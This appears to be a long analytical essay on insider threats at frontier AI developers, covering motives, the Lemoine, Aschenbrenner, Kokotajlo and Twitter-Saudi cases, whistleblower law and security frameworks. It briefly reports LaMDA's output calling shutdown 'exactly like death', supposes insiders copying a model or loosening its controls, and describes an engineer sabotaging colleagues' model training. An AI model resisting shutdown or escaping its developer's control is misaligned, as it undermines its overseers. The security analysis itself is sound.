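The Manhattan Project was a secret government programme during a world war. It recruited quickly and could not be selective about talent, and the FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, shared the job of catching spies. The project's director, General Leslie Groves, later said that his security staff had focused more on preventing leaks than on finding disloyal people. He had also worried that Congress might discover the project and cut off its funding. A modern company faces different pressures, and its staff can resign, criticise it in public or lobby a government, none of which was realistic for a physicist at Los Alamos in 1944.

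The United States also had only one bomb project, so it was clear whose monopoly Hall was trying to prevent. Several American companies are now developing frontier AI. An employee who fears a concentration of power might be worried about his own employer, and might see a rival American company as a sufficient counterweight. Money is also a more likely motive than it was at Los Alamos, because private AI development is already commercial and the usual penalties for passing on secrets are lighter.

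The atomic and AI cases differ most in how much work remains for the recipient. Soviet spies sent about 10,000 pages from the Manhattan Project, fewer than prosecutors said Linwei Ding copied from Google, and the Soviets needed an enormous industrial effort to turn them into a bomb. Stolen model weights are closer to a finished weapon, while algorithmic secrets are more like the bomb design. The value of such secrets also depends on what else the recipient lacks. A lagging developer that lacks chips gains little from a better algorithm, just as the Soviets could not use the bomb design until they had plutonium.

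Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, warn that treating AI like nuclear technology inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Their objection concerns regulation and does not weaken the evidence about motive. A person can betray an employer to correct an imbalance of power whether or not the technology proves as decisive as the bomb. The objection does, however, make historical estimates of the time saved by nuclear espionage a poor basis for predicting what a stolen AI secret would be worth.

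## AI staff who acted on their beliefs about AGI

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave away atomic secrets because of what they believed about the bomb and the countries that might own it. Many people at AI developers hold strong beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Since 2022, several of them have given up a job or a large sum of money over those beliefs. Most resigned or protested openly, and there is no public record of anyone stealing a developer's secrets or sabotaging a model because of their views on AGI.

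### What each belief could lead an insider to do

An employee who thinks AGI is too dangerous to build has little reason to steal a model, because the theft would only give someone else a dangerous system and might speed up competition between developers. They have more reason to resign and campaign, publish documents that reveal the danger or, at the extreme, sabotage a training run.

Other people accept that someone will build AGI but worry that a single company or country will control it. Theodore Hall had the same worry about the atomic bomb and passed secrets to the Soviet Union. This worry could lead an insider at an AI developer to pass secrets to a rival company or country that is behind. It could also lead an employee to warn regulators that the company's leaders were training a secret loyalty into a model.

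Someone who thinks AGI should be open to all would publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody could undo the release. The belief is respectable, and in the summer of 2026 a public letter defended open-weight models. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic did not sign the letter and published its own position three days later. In that statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States. Any large developer will employ some people who disagree with its policy on releasing models.

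Amodei's warning reflects a belief that one's own side must win, which can make an insider safer or more dangerous. An engineer who wants the United States to stay ahead will want to keep secrets from China, while one who wants China to win has a reason to take them there. Insiders can also be loyal to a company, and an employee who trusts only his own employer with AGI might hide a safety problem that would delay the company.

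Finally, an employee may believe that the AI itself deserves protection. Even without a buyer or a foreign state involved, he might copy a model before the company retires it, loosen its controls or speak publicly on its behalf.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, a senior software engineer at Google, lost his job in 2022 after claiming that LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots, was sentient (able to perceive and feel). He had been testing whether it produced discriminatory language or hate speech, and its answers about rights and the ethics of robotics convinced him that it was more than a program. According to MobileSyrup (2022), he sent executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?" in April, and also spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical activities at Google.

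In June Lemoine took his claim to *The Washington Post* and published transcripts of his conversations with LaMDA. Google put him on paid leave and dismissed him on 22 July. According to early reports, he had hired a lawyer for the chatbot. Lemoine said he had only introduced the lawyer to LaMDA, after it asked him to find one (Lodewick, 2022, *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*).

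In one transcript, LaMDA's output described being turned off as "exactly like death". *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine* (Cabral, 2022) reports that Google discussed Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient with him for many months, by the company's account, and found it "wholly unfounded". An AI specialist in Singapore told Cabral that LaMDA could not be sentient without general intelligence. That test is doubtful, since many people think animals can feel without it. He also pointed out that LaMDA had trained on trillions of words, which is a stronger argument because a system trained on so much human writing could write about fearing death whether or not it felt anything.

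Google accused Lemoine of persistently breaking rules that protect product information, so by its account confidential material left the company. The transcripts would have been little help to anyone trying to build a copy of LaMDA. Nobody has reported that he took code or weights, although someone who believed a program feared death might have tried to get it out of the company.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

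Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed him and a colleague for allegedly leaking information, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *The Information*. Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about why he was dismissed.

That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures AGI would require. He said he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster and then shared the document with three outside researchers for feedback, which he called normal practice at OpenAI at the time. When he asked what was confidential in it, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–28. He replied that OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for superalignment.

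He believed the real reason for his dismissal was an earlier memo. In 2023 he had written that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members and received a formal warning from human resources. He says the company later told him that the memo was why it dismissed him instead of warning him again.

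OpenAI denies this. A spokeswoman said that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* reports that she also disputed his description of the company's security and of a breach by an outside hacker. She said OpenAI had dealt with the breach and told its board before he joined. Aschenbrenner says the incident he describes happened a few weeks after the memo, when he already worked there, so either one side has the date wrong or they mean different incidents.

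Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that a document went to outsiders but dispute whether it contained anything secret. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) reports a separate allegation from two people, who said they had heard Aschenbrenner tell the head of another AI company how many GPUs OpenAI had. Both men deny that the conversation took place, and the allegation had nothing to do with Aschenbrenner's dismissal.

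Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to control the most important AGI infrastructure and protect its secrets from the Chinese Communist Party. Because he believed his own side must win, he demanded stronger defences against insiders and spies. A company that treats every employee with strong political views as a risk could lose the people most concerned about theft.

It is hard to assess how much he lost. He was dismissed just before his first shares were due to vest. OpenAI still offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed an agreement restricting what he could say, and he refused on principle. Two months after his dismissal he published a long essay on AGI and launched an investment fund. His reputation for principle helped him attract investors, and Goldman reports that the fund was managing more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. Some former colleagues suspected that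 he had been preparing the fund while still at OpenAI, though Goldman cites no evidence beyond the speed of the launch.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit terms

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned two years later because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly when AGI arrived. He refused to sign its exit agreement, which put his equity at risk. TIME valued that equity at about $2 million, and he roughly estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

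The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement in *Vox* in May 2024. According to her report, which Futurism quotes, the agreement banned former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Departing staff had 60 days to decide. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from its occasional share sales, which were their only way to turn the equity into cash.

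OpenAI's terms put at risk shares that people had already earned, as well as unvested ones, and the company used this threat to secure their silence as well as its secrets. The terms could also have had the perverse effect of making an anonymous leak look less risky than open criticism. A former employee who criticises the company under his own name is certain to be noticed, so he would expect to lose the whole $2 million. If he leaked a document anonymously and had, for illustration, a one in ten chance of being identified, his expected loss would be $200,000, though he would also risk a lawsuit.

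After the *Vox* report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It also released most former staff from the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo may therefore have lost nothing, but he could not have known that when he refused to sign. He remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, and nobody has accused him of breaking it. He was willing to lose the money so that he could criticise the company, which he could do without revealing how it trains its models.

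### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He said both were racing towards AI that could improve itself and become far more capable than people. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he called for more coordination between developers and perhaps a temporary pause in improving models.

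Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and his first shares would have vested after six. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised both companies, so it is hard to see a financial motive. The value of what he gave up at Anthropic is not public, but he probably sacrificed less than Kokotajlo, because he had not yet earned the shares.

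Coxon told reporters that colleagues at Anthropic described the next few years with terms such as "endgame" and "crunch time". This revealed something of the mood inside the company, but he is not reported to have taken any technical secrets. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to.

His fear was common among the colleagues he left. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He stayed, and said Anthropic was trying its best. Since he and Coxon shared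 a fear but made different choices, an employer can predict little about what an employee will do from what he fears.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the statement, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

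The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, relays a rough count of signatories by company:

| Company | Signatories | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Staff on LinkedIn include salespeople and recruiters, so the share among researchers is probably higher.

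Signing the letter was hardly an act of defiance, since Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it and both companies endorsed it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the wording. The letter contained no company secrets, and no signatory is known to have suffered for signing.

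Yet on the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories still hid their names, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. Some may have feared their managers, while others may have wanted to avoid attention online or have signed before they knew their employer approved. The letter is good evidence that worry about AGI is widespread among staff, but it gives little indication of what they would sacrifice for it.

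### Has anyone stolen or sabotaged over AGI?

The closest public cases are leaks of model weights by people outside the developer. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. The leaker's identity and motive are unknown. In January 2024, an older model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Either person may have believed that AI models should be openly available, but neither is known to have had any belief about AGI.

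The lack of a known theft is weaker evidence than it may seem. The public record will contain far more protest than theft, because people who resign in protest want attention and thieves try to avoid it. Sabotage might look like a training run that failed for ordinary reasons. Hall's name did not become public until half a century after he passed on the design of the bomb.

But there are good reasons to expect few such thefts. Those who most fear AGI would usually increase the danger by stealing it. People who want open models can work for a company that publishes its weights, and those who distrust one developer can join another.

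Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Coxon each accepted losing money for a belief, which shows that a developer cannot rely on pay to control everyone. It does not show that they would have accepted prison or betrayed a colleague's trust. Coxon and Kokotajlo thought their employers were behaving recklessly, so they left and said so.

Screening staff for these beliefs would fail for the same reason as screening them for debt. Hundreds of people at Anthropic signed a letter about the risk of losing control of AI, and none of them is known to have stolen anything. A company that removed all such signatories would lose many of its safety researchers without any evidence that it had become safer.

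### Whistleblowing and betrayal

Whistleblowers disclose wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, and reveal no more than they need to. An insider who betrays the company gives its secrets to someone who will use them. The difference depends on what the person disclosed and to whom. A sincere motive, which Hall also had, is not enough to make someone a whistleblower. An employee who sends a regulator the results of a failed safety test is blowing the whistle, but one who sends the training code to a foreign laboratory is not, even if both want to make the world safer.

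Press reports use the word "whistleblower" loosely. The headline of Mills' article calls Coxon a whistleblower, but he accused Anthropic of no specific breach and disclosed no documents. Aschenbrenner's memo to the board was closer to whistleblowing, although it stayed inside the company. Lemoine's approach to a congressional committee was the kind of act that whistleblower laws exist to protect, but his publication of transcripts was not.

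Since 2016, federal law has protected people from trade-secret liability when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. This does little to help an employee who thinks his employer's legal conduct could end in disaster.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Kokotajlo, published a letter asking for a "right to warn". They complained that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem, according to The Hill. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

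### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and partly met this demand. Employees can now report a danger even if the developer has broken no law, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a certain kind, such as the model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. Employees can also report breaches of the act itself.

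The developer may not punish an employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. If an employee sues and shows that his report contributed to his punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished him anyway. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to whoever made the report, and pass reports to their directors every quarter.

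SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and probably many researchers. A pre-training researcher such as Coxon might not qualify. Employees who do qualify are protected only if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The law does not protect a post on X or a newspaper interview, so it would not clearly have stopped OpenAI from banning public criticism in its exit agreement.

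In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and members of the House introduced a matching bill. The bills would protect employees and contractors, including when they report security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, the subject of Aschenbrenner's memo. Workers could complain to the Department of Labor and seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not make them sign these rights away. Neither bill appears to have become law.

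### Do lawful channels reduce leaking?

Supporters of such laws argue that people leak because they have no better way to be heard. The "right to warn" signatories accepted that staff should first use a proper anonymous process once one existed, but wanted to keep the freedom to speak in public until then.

The earlier rule for a believer makes the argument more exact. He leaks if *V* > *p* × *L*, meaning that the result matters more to him than the risk of punishment. Suppose that he can instead make a protected report at no cost to himself, with a chance *q* of achieving the same result. He now leaks only if:

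*V* > *p* × *L* ÷ (1 − *q*)

If half of all reports succeed, an employee must value the result twice as much as he would without the channel to choose the leak. If reports never succeed, the channel makes no difference to his choice. A hotline would therefore deter leaks only if staff expected someone to act on their reports.

An employee whose report fails can still leak, and may now be angrier. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, he went to the board and got a warning for it, which would teach his colleagues to avoid that route. Gathering documents for a regulator can also look like theft in a company's security logs, and the copies may end up somewhere less secure. But someone who has complained formally is an obvious suspect if the same information later appears in the press, which gives them a reason not to leak.

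No study appears to have measured the effect at AI developers, and SB 53 is too recent to have provided much evidence. The channels will probably work best for someone who has found a specific danger that a regulator could order the company to fix. They can do much less for someone who thinks no private company should be building AGI, because California's attorney general has no power to ban companies from building it.

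## Recruitment and pressure by a foreign state in the Twitter case

People working for a Saudi prince recruited two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, who then looked up private details of users who had criticised the Saudi royal family. By contrast, the AI staff who resigned or protested over AGI acted on their own initiative. Twitter (now X) was not an AI developer, but the case is useful because US court records document the recruitment almost call by call.

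A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. Alzabarah left the United States in 2015 and has not stood trial, so the case against him remains an allegation. Most of it comes from FBI agent Letitia Wu's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (2019).

### Abouammo's watch and payments

Abouammo, a US citizen, looked after prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. In April 2014 a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy asked Twitter to verify a news personality's account, which meant marking it as genuine. Twitter gave Abouammo the task, and he invited the firm to send him any other requests about the Saudi government. A business council then asked him to arrange a tour of Twitter's San Francisco office for Saudi entrepreneurs.

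Abouammo met Bader Binasaker on that tour in June. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Abouammo* (2024) describes Binasaker as the "right-hand-man" of Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. The same day, Binasaker asked Abouammo to verify the prince's account, a normal request for someone in Abouammo's job. Over the next few days, Binasaker also phoned him and emailed him photographs of the visit.

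Abouammo and Binasaker met again in London that December. Binasaker gave him a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. Twitter required staff to report any gift worth more than $100. The two men also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account with over a million followers that accused the royal family of corruption. Within a week, Abouammo opened the account's private details in an internal tool called Profile Viewer. He did so on six more days by late February 2015, and looked up a second account that Binasaker had complained about.

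On 13 February 2015 Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Abouammo left Twitter in May, and Binasaker sent another $100,000 that July and a further $100,000 in January 2016. The two men had used WhatsApp, an encrypted messaging service, and investigators never recovered their messages. The trial judge therefore found no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed on the data, but "a significant amount of circumstantial evidence" that he had.

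### Alzabarah's searches and flight

Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, came to the United States in 2005 on a Saudi scholarship. He was a site reliability engineer at Twitter, where he helped keep the service running. In February 2015, Ahmed Almutairi, whose marketing company worked for the royal family, called him, and they had dinner three days later. Almutairi remarked online that Alzabarah was the only Saudi working at Twitter.

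Binasaker came to Washington with an official delegation in May. Alzabarah told his wife that the prince's office had asked to see him, flew across the country to Washington and stayed for less than 12 hours. A week later he viewed @mujtahidd's account details. Wu alleges that by mid-November Alzabarah had viewed the data of more than 6,000 users, about 5,500 of them on a single day. Saudi police had already asked Twitter for emergency disclosures about at least 33 of these accounts.

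The evidence that Alzabarah passed on data is more direct than the evidence against Abouammo. On 6 June Alzabarah accessed four accounts, and a few hours later Binasaker saved a note about the same accounts. The note gave the time of one user's latest login, which was more recent than anything Twitter had officially sent to the Saudis.

When Twitter confronted Alzabarah on 2 December 2015, he admitted accessing users' accounts but said he did it out of curiosity. He was worried about his job and his work visa, which Twitter sponsored. The company took his laptop and put him on leave. That evening an associate drove him around his neighbourhood and phoned Binasaker, who contacted the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles. FBI agents were watching the apartment, but Alzabarah flew out the next morning with his wife and daughter, and emailed his resignation from the plane. Within a month he was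 using an email address at Binasaker's foundation and, according to Wu, working on a team that monitored and manipulated social media.

### Abouammo's conviction and appeals

FBI agents visited Abouammo in Seattle in October 2018. He told them that he had opened the @mujtahidd account but had given Binasaker nothing from it. He also said that the watch was worth about $500 and that Binasaker had paid him $100,000 for consulting after he left Twitter. He went upstairs to find an invoice for this work, and the file's metadata showed that he had created it while the agents waited.

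According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, a jury convicted Abouammo on six counts on 9 August 2022. These included fraud, money laundering, falsifying a record and acting as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General. The jury acquitted him on five other fraud counts. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison, below the recommended range of 70 to 87 months, and ordered him to forfeit $242,000.

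To convict someone of the agent offence, prosecutors must show that the person acted under a foreign government's direction or control. They do not have to prove that the person stole a trade secret or had a particular motive, such as money or patriotism. Linwei Ding, by contrast, approached the Chinese state himself by applying to a talent programme.

In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld Abouammo's convictions but overturned his sentence (*United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, 2024). The trial judge had used the watch and two of the payments to estimate Twitter's loss, but the appeals court called the link between Abouammo's profit and the company's loss too tenuous. The size of a bribe roughly reflects what the information is worth to the buyer, or how little the seller will accept, but the harm can fall on someone else. At the original sentencing, a woman testified that Saudi authorities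 had imprisoned and tortured her brother, a humanitarian worker, over a satirical Twitter account, and that he had since disappeared. The appeals court's opinion does not link his arrest to either employee's searches.

The trial court scheduled a new sentencing hearing for 26 June 2025, and Abouammo left prison that month. On 11 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Abouammo v. United States* that he should not have been tried in San Francisco for falsifying the invoice, because he had created it in Seattle. The ruling did not affect his other convictions, including the one for acting as a Saudi agent, according to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

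### How the favours became a hold

Abouammo's recruitment began with requests he could properly grant. Through them, the Saudis learned who was responsible for their region and how helpful he was willing to be. Binasaker then moved the relationship from Twitter's email to private calls and a meeting abroad. Abouammo received the watch before any known payment, which fits Burkett's principle of reciprocation.

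Binasaker presented the real request as a complaint. He emailed Abouammo a file to make the case that @mujtahidd had broken Twitter's rules and Saudi law. Abouammo could tell himself that looking at the account was part of dealing with a difficult but important client, though he would have found that harder to believe after the money arrived in Lebanon.

The favours probably became compromising in December 2014, when Abouammo kept a watch he had not declared and accessed a user's account without a business reason. From then on, Binasaker could have ended Abouammo's career by telling Twitter. He did not have to make a threat for Abouammo to realise this.

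The Saudis' leverage over Abouammo was not very strong, however, because exposing him would have lost them a source and embarrassed the prince. Abouammo was able to resign, and Binasaker kept paying him despite being unhappy about the resignation. After the July 2015 payment, Abouammo asked whether Binasaker needed anything from Twitter, and he continued to pass requests to his former colleagues.

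Alzabarah became more dependent on Binasaker. In November 2015 he wrote a note thanking Binasaker for his support and promising not to announce his promotion at Twitter without Binasaker's permission. A month later he needed Binasaker's help to leave the country.

### Payment, patriotism and coercion

Coercion, in the strict sense, is a threat to harm something a person already has, such as their family's safety, their visa, their property or their reputation, unless they comply. Payment is an offer, and someone who refuses it is no worse off than before the recruiter appeared. A patriot needs neither payment nor threats, because he wants his country to have the information.

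There is strong evidence that Abouammo was paid. He received $300,000 and the watch, and put some of the money towards a home. He had no obvious patriotic reason to help Saudi Arabia. In March 2015 he wrote to Binasaker that "we will delete evil my brother". This may mean that he shared the cause, but Binasaker had just paid him $100,000.

Wu describes no payment to Alzabarah, but Alzabarah hoped for a reward. In private notes, he asked whether the money that Saudi Arabia had offered for information on terrorist attacks might apply to him. He also wanted a permanent position that would secure his family's future, and complained that officials had taken the credit for his work. He wrote that the issue was "not purely financial" but one of morals, honour and credit. After his promotion, he wrote that he was prouder of his work with Binasaker than happy about the new job. This could be patriotism,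 but wanting recognition from powerful people is also an ego motive.

The court records contain no explicit threat to either man, though some evidence is ambiguous. Abouammo told the FBI that he left Twitter partly because of "mounting pressure" from his Saudi contacts. That could mean threats, or only that Binasaker kept calling, as he did 11 times on one day in March 2015. That September, Binasaker sent him documents on the Saudi penalties for hacking and disclosing secrets. Abouammo could have read these as a warning about his own conduct, but Binasaker may have wanted to use them in complaints about other people's accounts.

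Alzabarah's notes also mention a problem of his father's that one phone call from the right official could solve. Wu does not say what the problem was, but Alzabarah was annoyed that nobody had made the call. The favour was a reward he had not received if the officials were only slow to do it, but withholding it was coercion if they had caused the problem or kept it going so that he would continue to help.

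### Is there evidence of pressure on AI staff?

No public case shows a foreign state using threats to make an employee of a frontier AI developer steal secrets. The evidence that it could happen is of mixed quality.

American prosecutors have proved in court that people working for China pressured residents of the United States through their relatives. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a campaign to force a former Chinese official living in New Jersey to return to China. The organizers had flown his elderly father in from China to persuade him. The campaign was not aimed at obtaining technology, so the case does not prove that this method has been used against engineers.

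In October 2023, the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand security services jointly warned that China was stealing technology, including AI. Much of the intelligence behind the warning is secret, so outsiders cannot judge how often such theft involves coercion.

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. The law's text is public, but the claim that Beijing has used this duty against someone at an American AI developer is an inference. The law may also matter less than either side assumes, because a government willing to threaten someone's parents can do so without a statute.

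In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. *The Information*, also citing unnamed sources, reported that some employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek could not travel freely because the company held their passports. The reports suggest that Beijing regards AI researchers as holders of state secrets. Both concern people who work in China, and neither suggests that Beijing threatens researchers abroad.

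In April 2025, Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI risks to national security, argued more directly in its report *America's Superintelligence Project* that Beijing could coerce the many Chinese nationals at American AI developers. Its founders said on Joe Rogan's podcast that Chinese students in Berkeley had panicked during a power cut because they could not send regular reports to an official. If they missed one, the founders said, a relative might lose access to medicine or permission to travel. The story is second-hand, has no named witness and is about students, so it is weak evidence about staff at AI developers.

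We can infer, without relying on an unnamed source, that an engineer with parents in an authoritarian country is easier to threaten than one without. But this only describes what a government could do, and it applies to many people whom no government has approached. Similarly, the alleged Saudi contacts of Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI would not by themselves show coercion.

A state may want user data as well as model weights. Saudi Arabia wanted the identities of its critics, and many people now tell chatbots things they would not post on Twitter. An employee who can read users' conversations could be useful to such a government even without access to a model's code.

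### Insiders whom developers leave out of scope

Developers publish frameworks that list which attackers their security should be able to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 security standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. About a week earlier it had amended the standard to exclude two kinds of insider. One was the "state-compromised" insider, someone who works for a government, willingly or not. The other was the "sophisticated" insider, which Anthropic defined as anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights.

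This definition of "sophisticated" depends on access rather than skill. Alzabarah used an ordinary company tool he could already open. If that tool had processed model weights, he would have counted as sophisticated. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the change removed the requirement to stop theft by the employees best placed to commit it.

Anthropic left out states because ASL-3 applies to models that could help people with limited expertise make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A state with its own weapons scientists would gain little from such help. This is a reasonable argument about weapons, but a state might steal a model for its economic or military value, or to study how Anthropic built it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still excluded state-backed insiders.

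RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains why such insiders are so hard to stop. Of its five security levels, the third should stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, such as disgruntled employees, but only the fourth and fifth are meant to withstand major states. RAND lists bribery and extortion of staff among attackers' methods. Google DeepMind's framework uses these levels, and its February 2025 version recommended the fourth for models that could fully automate AI research.

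Some defences work regardless of an insider's motive. Neither Abouammo nor Alzabarah needed users' private data for his job. After December 2015 Twitter gave access only to people whose duties required it. That rule would have stopped both men if the company had adopted it earlier.

### Suspicion by national origin

A developer worried about coercion might watch employees from certain countries more closely. The obvious objection is that this is unfair to the great majority who have done nothing wrong. It may also be counterproductive, because people who feel distrusted have less reason to be loyal.

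The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, supports both parts of the objection. The department set out to prosecute economic espionage, but in many cases it accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese funding or affiliations. *MIT Technology Review* counted 148 defendants by late 2021. Nearly 90% were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted by then. Several prosecutions collapsed. In January 2022, for example, the department dropped its charges against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

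A survey of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023, found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but the figure is high even allowing for that.

The most damaging case of this kind began in 1950, when Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance over alleged communist links. The United States held him for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the development of its missiles. Officials had feared that he would help a rival state, and their treatment of him gave him a strong reason to do so.

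In a milder case from AI, the physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025. He wrote that his disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China, his country, was about 40% of his reason for leaving. He changed jobs lawfully, and no one has accused him of taking anything.

Security officials reply that their concern is governments, not ethnic groups. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, often said that Chinese people and Chinese Americans were themselves frequent victims of Beijing's pressure. When Matthew Olsen, the Justice Department's head of national security, ended the China Initiative, he said he had found no evidence that prosecutors acted out of bias. He accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception of the initiative, and said the department would keep prosecuting Chinese espionage.

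The officials are right that recruiters consider nationality. Almutairi noticed that Alzabarah was Twitter's only Saudi, and a security team that refused to consider nationality would have missed what the recruiter saw. But Abouammo was an American citizen, so a team that monitored only foreign staff would have missed him. Nationality, like debt or foreign ties, is also weak evidence about any one employee when many honest colleagues share it.

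It would make more sense to treat employees with relatives in such countries as people who may need protection. A developer could offer them a confidential way to report threats and promise that they would not lose their jobs for doing so. The promise matters most to someone whose right to stay in the country depends on that job, as Alzabarah's did. If an employee expects to lose his visa for reporting that a government has threatened his parents, he has a strong reason not to report it.

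## Sabotage and leaks by aggrieved staff at ByteDance and the CIA

Ego, the E in MICE, covers both the wish to be admired and the wish to hit back at someone. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, published examples of the first in a disciplinary report in September 2026. According to IT之家's *字节跳动通报 2026 年二季度内部违规案例* (2026), some staff showed off to outsiders about where they worked, then helped them look up confidential information. Nothing suggests that these employees had a grievance against the company.

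Disgruntlement starts with a quarrel, and Charney and Irvin point out that the injustice behind it need not be real, as long as it feels real and personal to the employee. Herbig listed disgruntlement as a separate motive and found it to be the strongest one for about one in eight American spies. One reason to list it separately is that it usually has a cause a manager could notice and perhaps put right, whereas a craving for admiration may not.

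Someone who wants admiration needs an audience, so he is likely to leak or boast, while someone who wants revenge may be content to ruin a colleague's work, even if he gains nothing and nobody learns who did it. The anger can also be limited to the employer. David Charney, a psychiatrist who has interviewed convicted spies, observed that those who were angry with their agency often still thought of themselves as patriots.

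### Three accounts of the ByteDance case

Tian Keyu joined ByteDance as an intern in 2021 and researched image generation on its commercial technology team. In August 2024 the company dismissed him for interfering with the training of colleagues' models. He admits interfering but disputes much of the rest.

Tian gave his version on a podcast in October 2026, and former colleagues replied with a long written statement. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) compares the two with what ByteDance announced in 2024:

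| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Unhappy with how the team shared out resources | Wanted to stop an intern who was shutting down others' programs | His own project was short of computing power |
| Duration | June and July 2024 | About five times in about ten days | March to the end of July 2024 |
| Target | One team's research project | One intern's programs | Two research projects |

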